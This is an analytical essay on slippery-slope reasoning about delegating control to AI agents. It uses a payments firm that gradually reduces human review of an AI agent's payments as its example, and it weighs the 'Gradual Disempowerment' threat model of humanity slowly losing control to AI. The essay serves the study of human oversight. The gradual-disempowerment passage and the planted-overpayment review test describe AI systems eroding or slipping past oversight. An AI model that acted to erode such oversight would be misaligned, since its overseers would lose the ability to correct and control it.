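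The last process starts with compassion. Drawing on David Hume, Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who must choose between applying a general rule and showing mercy to the person in front of them. The first judge to make an exception risks looking like a renegade. Each later exception looks more normal, so it takes less compassion to make one. Most of the judges may come to think there are too many exceptions but keep making them, because each judge enjoys the good deed while the whole system bears the damage. A manager who waives review so that a struggling supplier gets paid today is in the same position, and the reasons recorded for such waivers would get weaker over time.

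A fixed limit can stop a slide, but people can still argue for raising the limit. Suppose the payments firm exempts payments up to $5,000. Nobody can then claim that a $5,100 payment is exempt because it is similar to a $5,000 one, but they can argue for the same reason that the limit should be $5,100. Rizzo and Whitman stress that a slope blocked at the level of decisions can reappear at the level of rules, so the firm needs to track both exceptions to the limit and changes in it.

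They expect more sliding where decision-makers disagree about why the rule exists, and where its terms are vague. Even a precise term, such as "expected loss under $100", can be no help in practice. If nobody can estimate a payment's expected loss, managers will look at what their predecessors allowed.

Rizzo and Whitman accept that future managers can refuse a bad step, but reply that earlier steps may have made refusing more expensive or harder to justify, and that no single person controls what a whole organisation decides. Later managers may also be right to take the next step, since they will know more. By year five, with no trained reviewers left, unreviewed payment may well be the firm's best remaining option, but that doesn't show that it was wise to get into that position.

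### Which mechanisms a firm can reverse

Reversing a step does not always remove the pressure to take it again. The firm could raise the reviewed share from 60% to 70%, but it would still have the tools that made it easy to review only 60%. How hard that pressure is to remove depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Can the firm reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Lowered cost | Hardly. Tools and know-how remain, though an outside limit can make the next step expensive again |
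| Multi-peaked preferences | Yes, by another vote, until someone acts on the result in a way that costs a lot to undo |
| Enforcement need | Yes, by withdrawing the rule that people ignore |
| Equal treatment | Yes, by putting every department back under the same review |
| Administration cost | Yes, by adopting a simpler rule |
| Changed attitudes | Slowly, with new evidence, and only if someone kept the original reasons |
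| Tolerance of small changes | Yes, by putting the total in front of the people who approved the parts |
| Extension of precedent | On paper, if someone has the authority to cancel the earlier grounds |
| Shift in power | Rarely from inside, because the people who would ask for it have gone |
| Momentum | Yes, sometimes with one visible defeat |

Momentum can turn quickly because it is only a guess about who will win. According to a history of Prohibition that Volokh cites, New York's 1923 repeal of its state prohibition law greatly encouraged opponents of the ban because it was the first defeat for the ban's supporters. Precedent is harder to cancel than the table may suggest. Rizzo and Whitman note that courts struggle to separate rulings that bind later judges from those that count as exceptions. A firm would have to mark each waiver as a precedent or an exception when granting it.

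A mechanism that is easy to reverse can set off one that isn't. Suppose the payments firm notices in month 30 that departments keep demanding the exemptions other departments have. It can still refuse the demands or cancel all the exemptions. If it gives in every time until month 60 and then closes the review team, it can still cancel the exemptions, but it has nobody left to do the reviews.

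## Judging whether a slippery-slope argument is strong or fallacious

A firm that finds a mechanism by which one delegation step makes the next more likely still has to decide whether that is reason enough to refuse the step. Many people would dismiss the worry as a fallacy. Logic textbooks have encouraged this, although they disagree about what the mistake is. Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, found three treatments in them. The conceptual treatment links slippery slopes to vagueness and the heap, the precedential treatment to the need to treat similar cases alike, and the causal treatment to actions that are likely to set off a series of bad events. Govier separates four kinds of argument that people have called slippery slopes and contends that two of them need not involve any logical error.

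Walton's classification also has four kinds, which Rizzo and Whitman list as sorites, precedent, causal, and a "full" type that combines the other three.

### Which types can be sound

The conceptual type fails because, like the heap argument, it depends on tolerance.

The precedential type can be sound, but it often rules out less than its users think. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, calls it a consistency argument: a reason for doing one thing is not good enough if it would equally justify something wrong. Suppose the finance manager lets the agent pay the electricity company without review because it has never made a mistake with that supplier. The same reason would cover a $200,000 bill, which nobody wants to leave unreviewed. The manager can answer, as a court can, with a narrower reason that covers only bills under $500. The objection rules out the exemption only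 if every reason for the exemption also covers the $200,000 bill. A critic who accepts the narrower reason but expects later managers to ignore it is making a causal argument, because the objection now depends on a prediction about what people will do.

Jefferson (2014), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, calls the causal type "empirical" and considers it the most common. Hinton doesn't think it should be called a slippery slope. On his view, a warning that trying a drug leads to addiction is the same kind of reasoning as a warning that polluting a river kills the wildlife, because the addict never commits himself to the view that the next dose is reasonable. Authors also disagree about whether vagueness has a role in these arguments, as Stancu (2026) notes in *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between*. A manager deciding on a delegation step needs to know whether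 the prediction is accurate and how bad the end would be, whatever the argument is called.

Walton offers five questions to ask about such an argument:

1. Which links between the first step and the bad end does the argument state?
2. Which links are missing?
3. Which links are weakest and need more evidence?
4. Does the argument claim that the bad end must follow?
5. Does it show that the end would be catastrophic?

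Hinton objects that the first four questions only collect information, since no answer to them would defeat the argument. They become more useful when we use the answers to estimate how much the step changes the chance of the bad outcome.

### The difference a step makes

A step is to blame for a bad end only to the extent that it makes the end more likely. The firm therefore needs two estimates, the chance of the bad end if it takes the step and the chance if it refuses. The expected cost of the slope is:

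(chance if taken − chance if refused) × harm of the bad end

The step is worth taking if its own value, apart from the slope, is greater than this cost.

Suppose the payments firm is considering letting the agent pay one department's small invoices without review. A critic fears that the firm will end up with no review at all, which in the review example was 100 units worse than full review. She describes five links:

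1. Other departments get the same exemption.
2. The firm raises the limit to cover large payments.
3. It cuts the review team to a few people.
4. Those few stop catching mistakes.
5. The board decides that review isn't worth paying for.

If each of the five links has a 0.8 chance of happening once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. But the other departments might get exemptions even if this one doesn't. If the first link has a 0.61 chance without the step, and the other links stay at 0.8, the firm has about a 0.25 chance of ending up with no review anyway. The step adds only about 0.08 to that chance, so the exemption is worth having if it saves more than about 8 units. A critic who overlooks the 0.25 might put the expected loss at 33 units and wrongly reject an exemption that saves 12.

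A defender of the step can make the opposite mistake by dismissing the argument because a chain of five uncertain links will probably break somewhere. The chain does break two times out of three, but the one-in-three chance of harm still outweighs the step's benefit of 5 units.

Subtracting 0.25 from 0.33 is correct only if 0.33 covers every way of reaching the bad end after the step. Suppose instead that the 0.25 comes from a separate source, such as a parent company that may order full automation whether or not the firm grants the exemption. The chance of no review after the step is then 1 − (0.67 × 0.75), or about 0.50, so the step adds about 0.25. The exemption would have to be worth more than about 25 units.

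Small errors in the estimate for each link change the result a lot. A chain of five links has a 0.59 chance of reaching the end if each link has a 0.9 chance, but only 0.17 if each has a 0.7 chance. Few people can tell a 0.7 from a 0.9 by instinct, so a story in which every link sounds likely is weak evidence that the last step will happen. The firm should find out how often each link has happened before, in its own records or in similar firms.

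By writing out the links, the firm may also find a better choice than refusing. If the bank caps unreviewed payments and this lowers the chance of the second link to 0.2, the chance of no review falls to about 0.08 with the exemption and 0.06 without it. The exemption then has to be worth only about 2 units.

### When the links depend on each other

Multiplying works because each 0.8 is the chance of a link given the earlier ones. People usually estimate each link by itself, and multiplying those estimates is right only if the links are independent. If the firm knows only that each link taken alone has a 0.8 chance, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the links always happen together, and 0 if no two links ever fail together, because the five 0.2 chances of failure then add up to 1 and one link is certain to fail.

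How the dependence between links arises matters as much as how strong it is. Suppose there is an even chance that a firm's management becomes keen on automation. Each link has a 0.95 chance in a keen firm and a 0.65 chance in an indifferent one. The average is still 0.8, but the chance of completing all five links rises from 0.33 to about 0.44, because keen firms usually complete every one.

The exemption itself may make management keen, perhaps because the savings impress the board. In that case, refusing it leaves the chance of no review at 0.25. But management may already be keen, in which case refusal would hardly slow the firm down, though it might stop an indifferent one. Suppose refusal lowers the chance of the first link from 0.95 to 0.90 in a keen firm and from 0.65 to 0.32 in an indifferent one.

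A step in the chain can also make later steps less likely. Suppose each extension annoys more of the staff, so the chances of the successive steps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and refusing the exemption lowers the first chance to 0.61, as before.

| How the links relate | Chance of no review if taken | Chance if refused | Difference | Step must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.328 | 0.250 | 0.078 | 7.8 units |
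| Shared pressure that the step creates | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.195 | 19.5 units |
| Shared pressure that exists anyway | 0.445 | 0.395 | 0.050 | 5.0 units |
| Each link provokes resistance | 0.067 | 0.051 | 0.016 | 1.6 units |

When the pressure would exist without this step, the bad outcome is more likely than in the independent case, but the step does less to cause it. A critic who shows that the firm is under heavy pressure to automate may therefore weaken her case against the exemption. She needs to show that the exemption adds to the pressure, as some of the mechanisms Volokh describes would. If the pressure comes from elsewhere, she should oppose its source.

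### The case against arguing this way

LaFollette accepts that some slippery-slope arguments are cogent but thinks people should avoid them in moral and political debate. He says such an argument only plays on people's fears unless there is evidence that the first step leads to the bad end, and anyone who has that evidence can present it directly without talking about slopes. He imagines Bob, an alcoholic who has not had a drink for two years and asks his counsellor whether he can have one at an office party. The best reason to say no is Bob's record of trying to drink just once. Many people drink without becoming alcoholics, so the same warning would be too cautious for them.

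This is a good reason to demand evidence, but evidence about a chain seldom covers the whole chain. The payments firm may know how often exemptions spread between departments but not whether a small review team stops catching mistakes. Listing the links shows the firm what it still has to find out. If it has a record like Bob's, in which several earlier exemptions all ended in no review, it can cite that record instead of listing the links.

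LaFollette also complains that people mostly use these arguments to defend the status quo. In 1846 a Protestant preacher argued against freeing American slaves by warning that black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. The prediction was accurate, but the outcome he feared wasn't bad. A critic of delegating control to AI likewise has to show that the predicted outcome is bad, since people may fear it only because it is unfamiliar.

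Refusing a step can also start a slippery slope. LaFollette imagines someone telling devoted parents not to go out for dinner, because one small indulgence may lead them to spend the children's college money on a cruise. He thinks never going out is more likely to do damage, because the parents would get into the habit of neglecting each other. The difference test allows for this by comparing the consequences of taking the step with those of refusing it. A firm that turns down every small trial may have nobody who knows how the agent fails, and may later adopt it everywhere at once when a competitor does. If that makes the bad outcome more likely than a trial would, the slippery-slope argument supports running the trial.

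*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (Enoch, 2001) makes a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. Such arguments rely on the fact that people are imperfect at making distinctions and acting on them. But people are also imperfect at judging which distinctions they can keep to, so they will fail to tell good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones.

Critics reject Enoch's argument on both conceptual and empirical grounds. Someone who misjudges one slippery-slope argument in five may still do better than someone who ignores them all. To pass the difference test, Enoch's conclusion also needs evidence that people who use a good slippery-slope argument become more likely to accept bad ones, and that this does more damage than giving up the good ones, such as the advice to Bob. Experiments can measure whether people can tell strong slippery-slope arguments from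 weak ones.

The probability of a bad outcome is hardest to estimate when it has never happened. Some people argue that the outcome is so terrible that any risk of it justifies refusing the first step, which Wibren van der Burg calls the apocalyptic slippery slope. LaFollette replies that any action could lead to disaster. Nobody would refuse to educate the poor in case it led to a nuclear meltdown, because nobody can see how it would. Worry about nuclear power is reasonable because we know how a reactor could melt down, but giving up nuclear power has risks too, such as depending more on fossil fuels.

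Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends a "precautionary slippery slope argument" for cases of severe uncertainty. A firm could adopt its own cautious rule of refusing a step if nobody could undo the bad outcome, a known mechanism leads towards that outcome, and refusing carries no comparable risk. The firm wouldn't need exact probabilities to apply this rule, but it would need a reason to think that the outcome is more likely if it takes the step than if it doesn't.

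### Testing "gradual disempowerment"

A much larger argument of the causal type concerns AI and society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover and without any AI system seeking power. Their argument rests on six claims, which form a chain:

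| Link | Support for it | How far the support goes |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people | In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers and soldiers | The dependence is well documented. That it explains why people are served is an inference |
| AI replaces people in most kinds of work and decision-making | Competition, and the low cost of copying AI systems | A forecast. Earlier technologies mostly left people other work to move into |
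| Systems that need people less serve them less | "Rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens | An analogy with one kind of state |
| Where a system already rewards harm, AI pursues the reward more effectively | Recommendation algorithms that have made online content more addictive | Early signs. The scale is an assumption |
| Trouble in one system spreads to the others | The tobacco industry used its money to influence both policy and culture | It can happen. How often is unknown |
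| People lose their influence for good | The earlier links | An assumption |

The argument depends heavily on the claim that AI will replace people in most work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm with strict human oversight will lose to competitors that give AI more control. They also argue that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement. Both mechanisms are specific enough to look for in hiring and enrolment figures, but they don't establish that AI would replace people in nearly all work.

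The claim that trouble spreads from one system to another matters just as much, because otherwise one system might correct another. The best example of how that correction could fail is a government that taxes AI companies and pays the money to citizens who have lost their jobs. The citizens keep an income, but it comes from a state that no longer depends on them. The tobacco example is less convincing, because many governments later taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them.

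The bad outcome also needs a clearer description before anyone can estimate how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay prosperous but lose their say in how the economy runs, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is presumably more likely and less harmful, so multiplying its probability by the harm of absolute disempowerment would exaggerate the danger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that one group can have control while another has lost it. On that view, a forecast of disempowerment should specify who loses influence and over what.

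Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who don't. If they are right, a firm that refuses a delegation step barely changes the chance of the bad end, because a competitor takes the step instead. Under the difference test, a single firm could therefore have almost no reason to refuse even if the bad end is very likely, unless it thinks a tiny difference matters because the harm would fall on everyone.

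Governments that can bind all competitors at once have much more effect on the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and to work much less well if some countries don't adopt them. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Even someone who believes that figure can't use it to judge a tax or an oversight rule without estimating how much the measure would lower that chance.

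### The missing resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out how people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. On this view, the links in the payments example would become less likely as people object, instead of staying at 0.8.

His evidence is largely historical. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American film and television writers went on strike partly over AI. He adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects results to vary by region, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and the Chinese state tightly controls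 its own AI industry. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, which is harder to believe if outcomes differ between large regions.

The objection is fair but goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and argue that AI weakens them. A strike loses its force once AI can do the strikers' work, and a state with AI-run police could stop unrest before it grew. But they don't estimate how much people could change before that point. Jedlička's history doesn't settle this either, since he grants that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

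Much of the disagreement therefore depends on timing. People who resist have leverage while employers and governments still need them. A strike can stop a company when AI does a tenth of office work, but it may achieve little when AI does nine tenths. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, but they leave open where the tipping points lie. Comparing those figures over time with the number of strikes, union contracts and laws that actually limit the use of AI would give some idea of whether resistance is growing faster than AI's role.

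## What experiments show about how people judge and take small steps

Enoch's objection to slippery-slope arguments depends on the claim that people cannot reliably tell good ones from bad ones. The fear of a slippery slope depends on the claim that people will accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once. Psychologists have run experiments on both claims, mostly with students and paid online volunteers, and have much better evidence about the first than about the second.

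### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, asked 60 psychology students to each rate how convincing four short arguments were, from 0 to 10, on topics such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. Some versions described a likely route from the first step to the bad outcome, for instance that doctors would struggle to write clear guidelines, and others described an unlikely one. The outcome was either very bad or moderately bad. The students found an argument more convincing when the route was likelier and when the outcome was worse.

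The expected harm of a slippery slope is the likelihood of the bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, so likelihood should matter more when the outcome is worse. The experiment did not detect that pattern. The researchers attributed this to the small sample and reported that they had found the pattern in later work.

Corner (2008), in his doctoral thesis *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, concludes from experiments like this that, contrary to Enoch, people can tell strong slippery-slope arguments from weak ones. That answers only part of the objection, because the students read in each scenario whether the outcome was likely, while the payments firm's board would have to work that out for itself.

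People may misjudge how extra steps affect a slippery-slope argument. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, asked 500 people to rate how logical some everyday warnings were. Half read that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. The others read the same warning without the $20. People rated the warnings as more logical when they included the middle step. Yet the longer prediction cannot be more likely, because spending the extra $20 is only one of the ways Dan could end up broke. The ratings were not strictly a mistake, since participants were judging logic rather than likelihood, and a middle step does help explain how the end could come about. Still, a five-link story about the payments agent can feel more convincing than its conclusion alone, even though each link lowers the chance that the whole story comes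 true.

### One new example moves the boundary

An experiment in the same 2006 paper tested how a vague category spreads. Another 60 students read about a fictional rule under which Finland protects land with an "unusually high" number of large animal species. Areas with 259 and 224 species had qualified, and areas with 149 and 114 had not. The students also read about another area, with either 218 or 194 species. Half of them read that it had qualified too, and had to decide about an area with 179.

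When the extra area had 194 species, 11 of 15 students said that the area with 179 qualified. When it had 218, none of 15 did. Distance explains the difference. The area with 179 species was 30 away from the nearest refusal, at 149. The extra area was closer than that when it had 194 species (15 away) but farther when it had 218 (39 away).

The other 30 students judged an argument that protecting the extra area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. They rated the argument more convincing when the extra area had 194 species, at 4.0 on average compared with 2.6, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Their ratings matched what the first group had done.

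Corner's thesis reports two further versions. In one, 40 students judged an area with 179 species twice. Most refused it after learning that an area with 218 had qualified, but half accepted it after also learning that one with 194 had, so one new example could change the same person's answer. In the other, 52 students read about an island that sorts crimes by whether they are punished with less or more than 20 years in prison. They rated the argument that putting one kind of assault in the lighter group would lead to armed assault with a gun being put there too. Ratings averaged 5.0 out of 10 when the first crime was assault with a knife, and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon.

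Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) report the same pattern in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. In their first experiment, probability had a robust effect on how strong people thought the arguments were. In the second experiment and a follow-up, people judged arguments stronger when similar items shared a category. In the third, people who were more confident in how they had sorted the items thought the argument was stronger, and this link depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

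The payments firm could slide in this way if it exempts suppliers with "a long clean record" from review. Suppose it has exempted suppliers with 224 and 218 faultless invoices and refused one with 149. A supplier with 179 is closer to the refused supplier, so refusing it seems right. If a manager then exempts a supplier with 194, the one with 179 is closer to an exempted supplier, so exempting it seems right, although its record hasn't changed.

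The students in these experiments were working out somebody else's rule from examples, so it was reasonable for them to revise their guesses when a new example arrived. The results show how precedent stretches a vague category, but not that people come to approve of something they had thought wrong. The groups were also small, nobody had anything at stake, and the rule contained no number. If the firm had written down "at least 200 faultless invoices", the supplier with 194 would have been a visible exception.

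### What an audience hears

People who hear a slippery-slope argument usually infer that the speaker opposes the first step. In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016) showed 23 people 24 short arguments, such as that legalising voluntary euthanasia will ultimately lead to legalising the involuntary kind, and asked what they could infer about the speaker. In 76.8% of cases, participants said that the speaker opposed the first step, and in 0.5% that the speaker supported it. Most of the other answers were irrelevant or repeated the argument.

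Readers seem to assume, without prompting, that someone who makes a slippery-slope argument opposes the first step. In an eye-tracking study, 24 students took 2.24 seconds to get past the second half of an argument if they had just read that the speaker favoured the first step, and 1.89 seconds if the speaker opposed it. Another 45 students found the arguments less persuasive when the speaker favoured the first step. So a manager who likes the exemption for small invoices, but wants the bank to cap unreviewed payments first, should probably propose the cap directly, because if she warns of a slippery slope, her colleagues are likely to think she opposes the exemption.

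Haigh and colleagues also asked 45 students how likely the bad outcomes were. The average was 0.18 in general and 0.25 supposing that the first step happened. The difference of 0.07 understates how much the students thought the step raised the risk, because the 0.18 covers both the case where the step happens and the case where it doesn't. If they thought the step had a 40% chance of happening, for example, then 0.18 = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × the chance without the step. That makes the chance without the step about 0.13 and the difference about 0.12. A board that compares the risk after a step with the risk in general will underestimate a slope in the same way, so it should ask how likely the outcome is if it refuses the step.

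The rise from 0.18 to 0.25 also doesn't show that the arguments changed anybody's mind, because the students gave all their ratings with the argument in front of them and may have believed in the connection beforehand. The group that rated persuasiveness was, on average, neutral about whether the arguments were persuasive.

### Who finds these arguments convincing

Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch ran 15 studies, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, and found that conservatives rated slippery-slope arguments as more logical than liberals did. Across the survey samples the standardised association was 0.24, so political ideology accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Ratings did not vary consistently with how far people were from the political centre.

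The difference also appeared in about 57,000 comments from four political communities on Reddit, but it was only a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT scored the comments, and it agreed exactly with human coders on only 67.5% of the ones they checked. The comments date from around February 2024, when a Democrat was president, so the conservative communities may have had more new policies to warn about.

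In a study of 501 people, careful thought lowered ratings of slippery-slope arguments. The researchers told half the participants to deliberate and hid the answer scale for ten seconds. This group's ratings averaged 4.00 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.49 for the others. Most of the drop came from conservatives, though the difference between the two political groups was not statistically significant. The arguments were all rather far-fetched. One claimed that eating an extra 100 calories today leads to gaining 15 pounds. The lower ratings could therefore reflect better judgement or just more scepticism about everything, and an experiment would have to include some strong arguments to tell which.

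Across eight samples from the United States, India and Türkiye, religious people also tended to find slippery-slope arguments more logical (Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki, 2026, *Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment*). This research suggests that when one board member always sees a slope and another never does, their disagreement may come partly from temperament, though the findings don't show who is right about a particular slope. It is probably more useful to ask both how likely each step is to lead to the next than to ask how worried they are.

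### Accepting by degrees

The foot-in-the-door experiment, which Freedman and Fraser published in 1966, is the classic evidence that a small step makes people more likely to accept a larger one. As *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes it, researchers made a small request of some people and three days later asked everyone to allow a home visit. Of those who had carried out the small request, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had received no earlier request.

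People who have said yes once may say yes again because they feel committed or because they have become more interested in the subject. The explanation that fits delegation best is that they can no longer refuse by saying "I never do this kind of thing". In Hinton's account of the slippery slope, the first step likewise gives up a principle that people would need later. For example, a finance manager who has never allowed an unreviewed payment can refuse a request by saying so, but after the first exemption she needs a reason specific to the case.

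One experiment cannot establish how large the effect usually is, and doing a favour for a stranger is very different from making a decision for which a manager has to answer to a board. The experiment also involved only two requests, so it shows that agreeing to one request can make people more likely to agree to the next, but not that the effect continues over a hundred small steps.

A different risk for the payments firm's reviewers is that they get used to the agent's conduct as it slowly gets worse. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four laboratory studies in which participants had to catch others cheating. Participants were less likely to criticise behaviour that worsened gradually than behaviour that changed abruptly.

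The 2009 finding is the most relevant in the literature for anyone overseeing an AI agent, but it needs independent support. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence that Gino committed fraud in research for a different article, published in 2012. She denies wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors, a project that collects information on the source of the data in Gino's joint papers, has a page for the 2009 article, but having a page there is not evidence against the article. The *Nameless+harmless=blameless* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications records a failed 2025 attempt to replicate a 2010 experiment by Gino, Shu and Bazerman on a different effect. Managers should treat the 2009 result as a plausible hypothesis to test on their own reviewers.

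Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch cite Welsh and colleagues (2015) and Garrett and colleagues (2016) as suggesting that people's own immoral behaviour tends to follow a slippery-slope pattern. It is unclear how much of this carries over to delegation, because someone who cheats usually knows that cheating is wrong and has to get used to it, while a manager who cuts review by one point may sincerely think the cut is right.

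### Small steps with AI systems

Recent experiments on AI come closer to the payments firm's situation. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) had people choose how much to delegate to an AI system in a series of tasks with seven videos. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each task (95% confidence interval 2% to 45%). Compounded from the first task to the seventh, the odds become about 3.3 times as high, with a range of 1.1 to 9.3 times based on the ends of the interval.

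Trust in the system did not rise similarly over the session, which is weak evidence against the idea that people delegated more because the system had earned their trust. But they may have delegated more because they learned the task or grew tired, and the researchers call the result exploratory. The choices also had no effect on the next task, so nobody experienced the consequences of delegating more.

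Participants in *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of people who coordinated work with an AI agent, said they grew more comfortable letting the system plan and act because its behaviour had become more predictable. One said they would intervene more at first and then let the agent act alone once it was consistently right. These are self-reports, though, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that people's stated preferences about delegation may not match what they do in real time.

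*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does test a choice, but it is a single decision to rely on the AI's output or act alone. The paper acknowledges that some workflows are instead a sequence of small decisions. None of these studies compared people offered a large handover all at once with people offered the same handover in small steps. That comparison would show whether gradualness itself makes people accept more.

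### Checks a firm can run

The payments firm could make that comparison with 30 of its managers. Fifteen of them, chosen at random, see a single proposal to cut review from 90% to 60%. The other fifteen see thirty proposals to cut it by one point each, and approve or refuse them in order. Both groups get the same figures on the agent's errors, because otherwise the second group might accept more just because it had learned more. If 11 managers in the gradual group end at 60% and only 4 in the other group accept it, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. With 9 and 6, it would arise nearly half the time, and the firm would learn little.

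A wide gap between the groups would show that the way the firm presents a change affects whether managers accept it, but not which group was right. The firm could then require someone to approve the whole change as one proposal.

To test whether its reviewers notice gradual deterioration, the firm can plant overpayments. For one group, the overpayments start at 1% of the invoice and grow by one point a week to 10%. For another group, the agent pays correctly for nine weeks and then overpays by 10%. The firm compares how many reviewers in each group object in the tenth week. It also counts those in the gradual group who objected earlier, since catching an overpayment at 3% is better than catching it at 10%.

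A manager can also change what she compares a proposal with. In the Finnish experiment, people's answers followed the nearest example. For a firm that changes something every month, that example is nearly always last month's arrangement, but she can compare the proposal with the arrangement from month 0 instead. She can also compare it with steps the firm has rejected. The students who turned down the area with 179 species could compare it with a refused area with 149, but later managers cannot do the same if the firm records only the steps it approved. The table of delegation steps should therefore include every rejected step, with the reason.

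Before a meeting about the next step, each manager can write down how likely the bad outcome is if the firm takes the step and if it refuses. Writing the estimates before anyone speaks keeps them from being influenced by how vivid the story is or who tells it. A year later, the firm can check the estimates against what happened. This won't show whether any single estimate was right, but after twenty or thirty steps the firm will know whose warnings tend to come true.

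## Drawing a line where there is no natural boundary: what legal thresholds teach

Suppose the payments firm decides to stop cutting human review at 75% of the agent's actions. Someone will ask why it didn't choose 74%, and nobody will have a good answer, because in the review example the difference is worth about $20 a year. A manager who wants further cuts can say that the line is arbitrary and the firm has no reason to respect it. Lawmakers often face this complaint, because they set voting ages, speed limits and tax bands on scales that have no natural breaks.

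### Why have a line, and why here

Calling a legal threshold arbitrary confuses whether there is good reason to have a line with whether there is good reason to put it at exactly that point. A country needs a voting age to keep five-year-olds from voting, but nobody can show that people become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday.

In *Louisville Gas Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not tax the recording of mortgages that ran for more than five years while exempting shorter ones. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that if the law may treat night differently from day, or children differently from adults, someone has to fix the point where the treatment changes. That point looks arbitrary when considered alone, and it could nearly as well lie a little to either side. He thought judges should accept the legislature's choice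 unless it was very far from any reasonable mark.

Under Holmes's test, a critic of the 75% line has to show that it is far from where it should be, for instance that 40% or 95% would be much better, and not just that 74% would do as well.

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguishes two objections to a slippery slope. The "horrible result" argument objects to what is at the bottom. His example is the fear that a time limit on experiments with human embryos will be repeatedly extended. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* reports that some people regard this limit as practical rather than moral. The "arbitrary result" argument objects to the slope itself, because any stopping place on it seems as good as the next.

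A good reason for having a line somewhere answers the arbitrary result argument, but it doesn't fully answer the horrible result argument, because people also have to keep to the line. LaFollette mentions drawing a line, which he finds in Williams and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, as one reply to slippery-slope arguments that rest on logic. He adds that people may slide anyway for psychological, social or political reasons.

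A reasonable threshold can still fail if it is too hard to check, as a limit on expected loss may be. A rule to review every payment above $5,000 is cruder, but anyone with access to the records can check it.

### Rule or standard

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 60 miles an hour", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". According to the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, the difference is that the people who write a rule work out what it requires before anyone acts, while a court applying a standard does so afterwards. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit decisions that come up often.

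The payments firm makes 10,000 such decisions a month. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge whether a payment is "unusual", judging all of them takes 333 hours, while software can compare 10,000 amounts with $5,000 almost instantly. But if the firm buys another company only once in ten years, it would waste time writing precise rules for how closely to check the agent's advice on the purchase.

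The disadvantage of rules, as Schauer emphasises, is that they are generalisations, so a rule will cover some cases outside its purpose and miss others within it. The $5,000 rule sends a routine $6,000 electricity bill to a reviewer but lets through a $900 payment to a fraudster.

A standard can also be arbitrary, which Endicott (2014), in *Arbitrariness*, defines as lacking a reason. Asgeirsson describes Endicott's example of a law that requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time". In a row of identical defendants, each waits one day longer for trial than the one before. A single day does not seem enough to turn a reasonable wait into an unreasonable one. But unless the courts are willing to try people who have clearly waited too long, they must at some point try one defendant and release the next. They then treat like cases differently, and no lawyer could have predicted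 which defendant would be the first to go free.

Asgeirsson points out that Endicott's version of the example relies on tolerance, which most theorists of vagueness reject. He thinks the main point survives without it, because it requires only that there be borderline cases, which the courts have to decide one way or the other.

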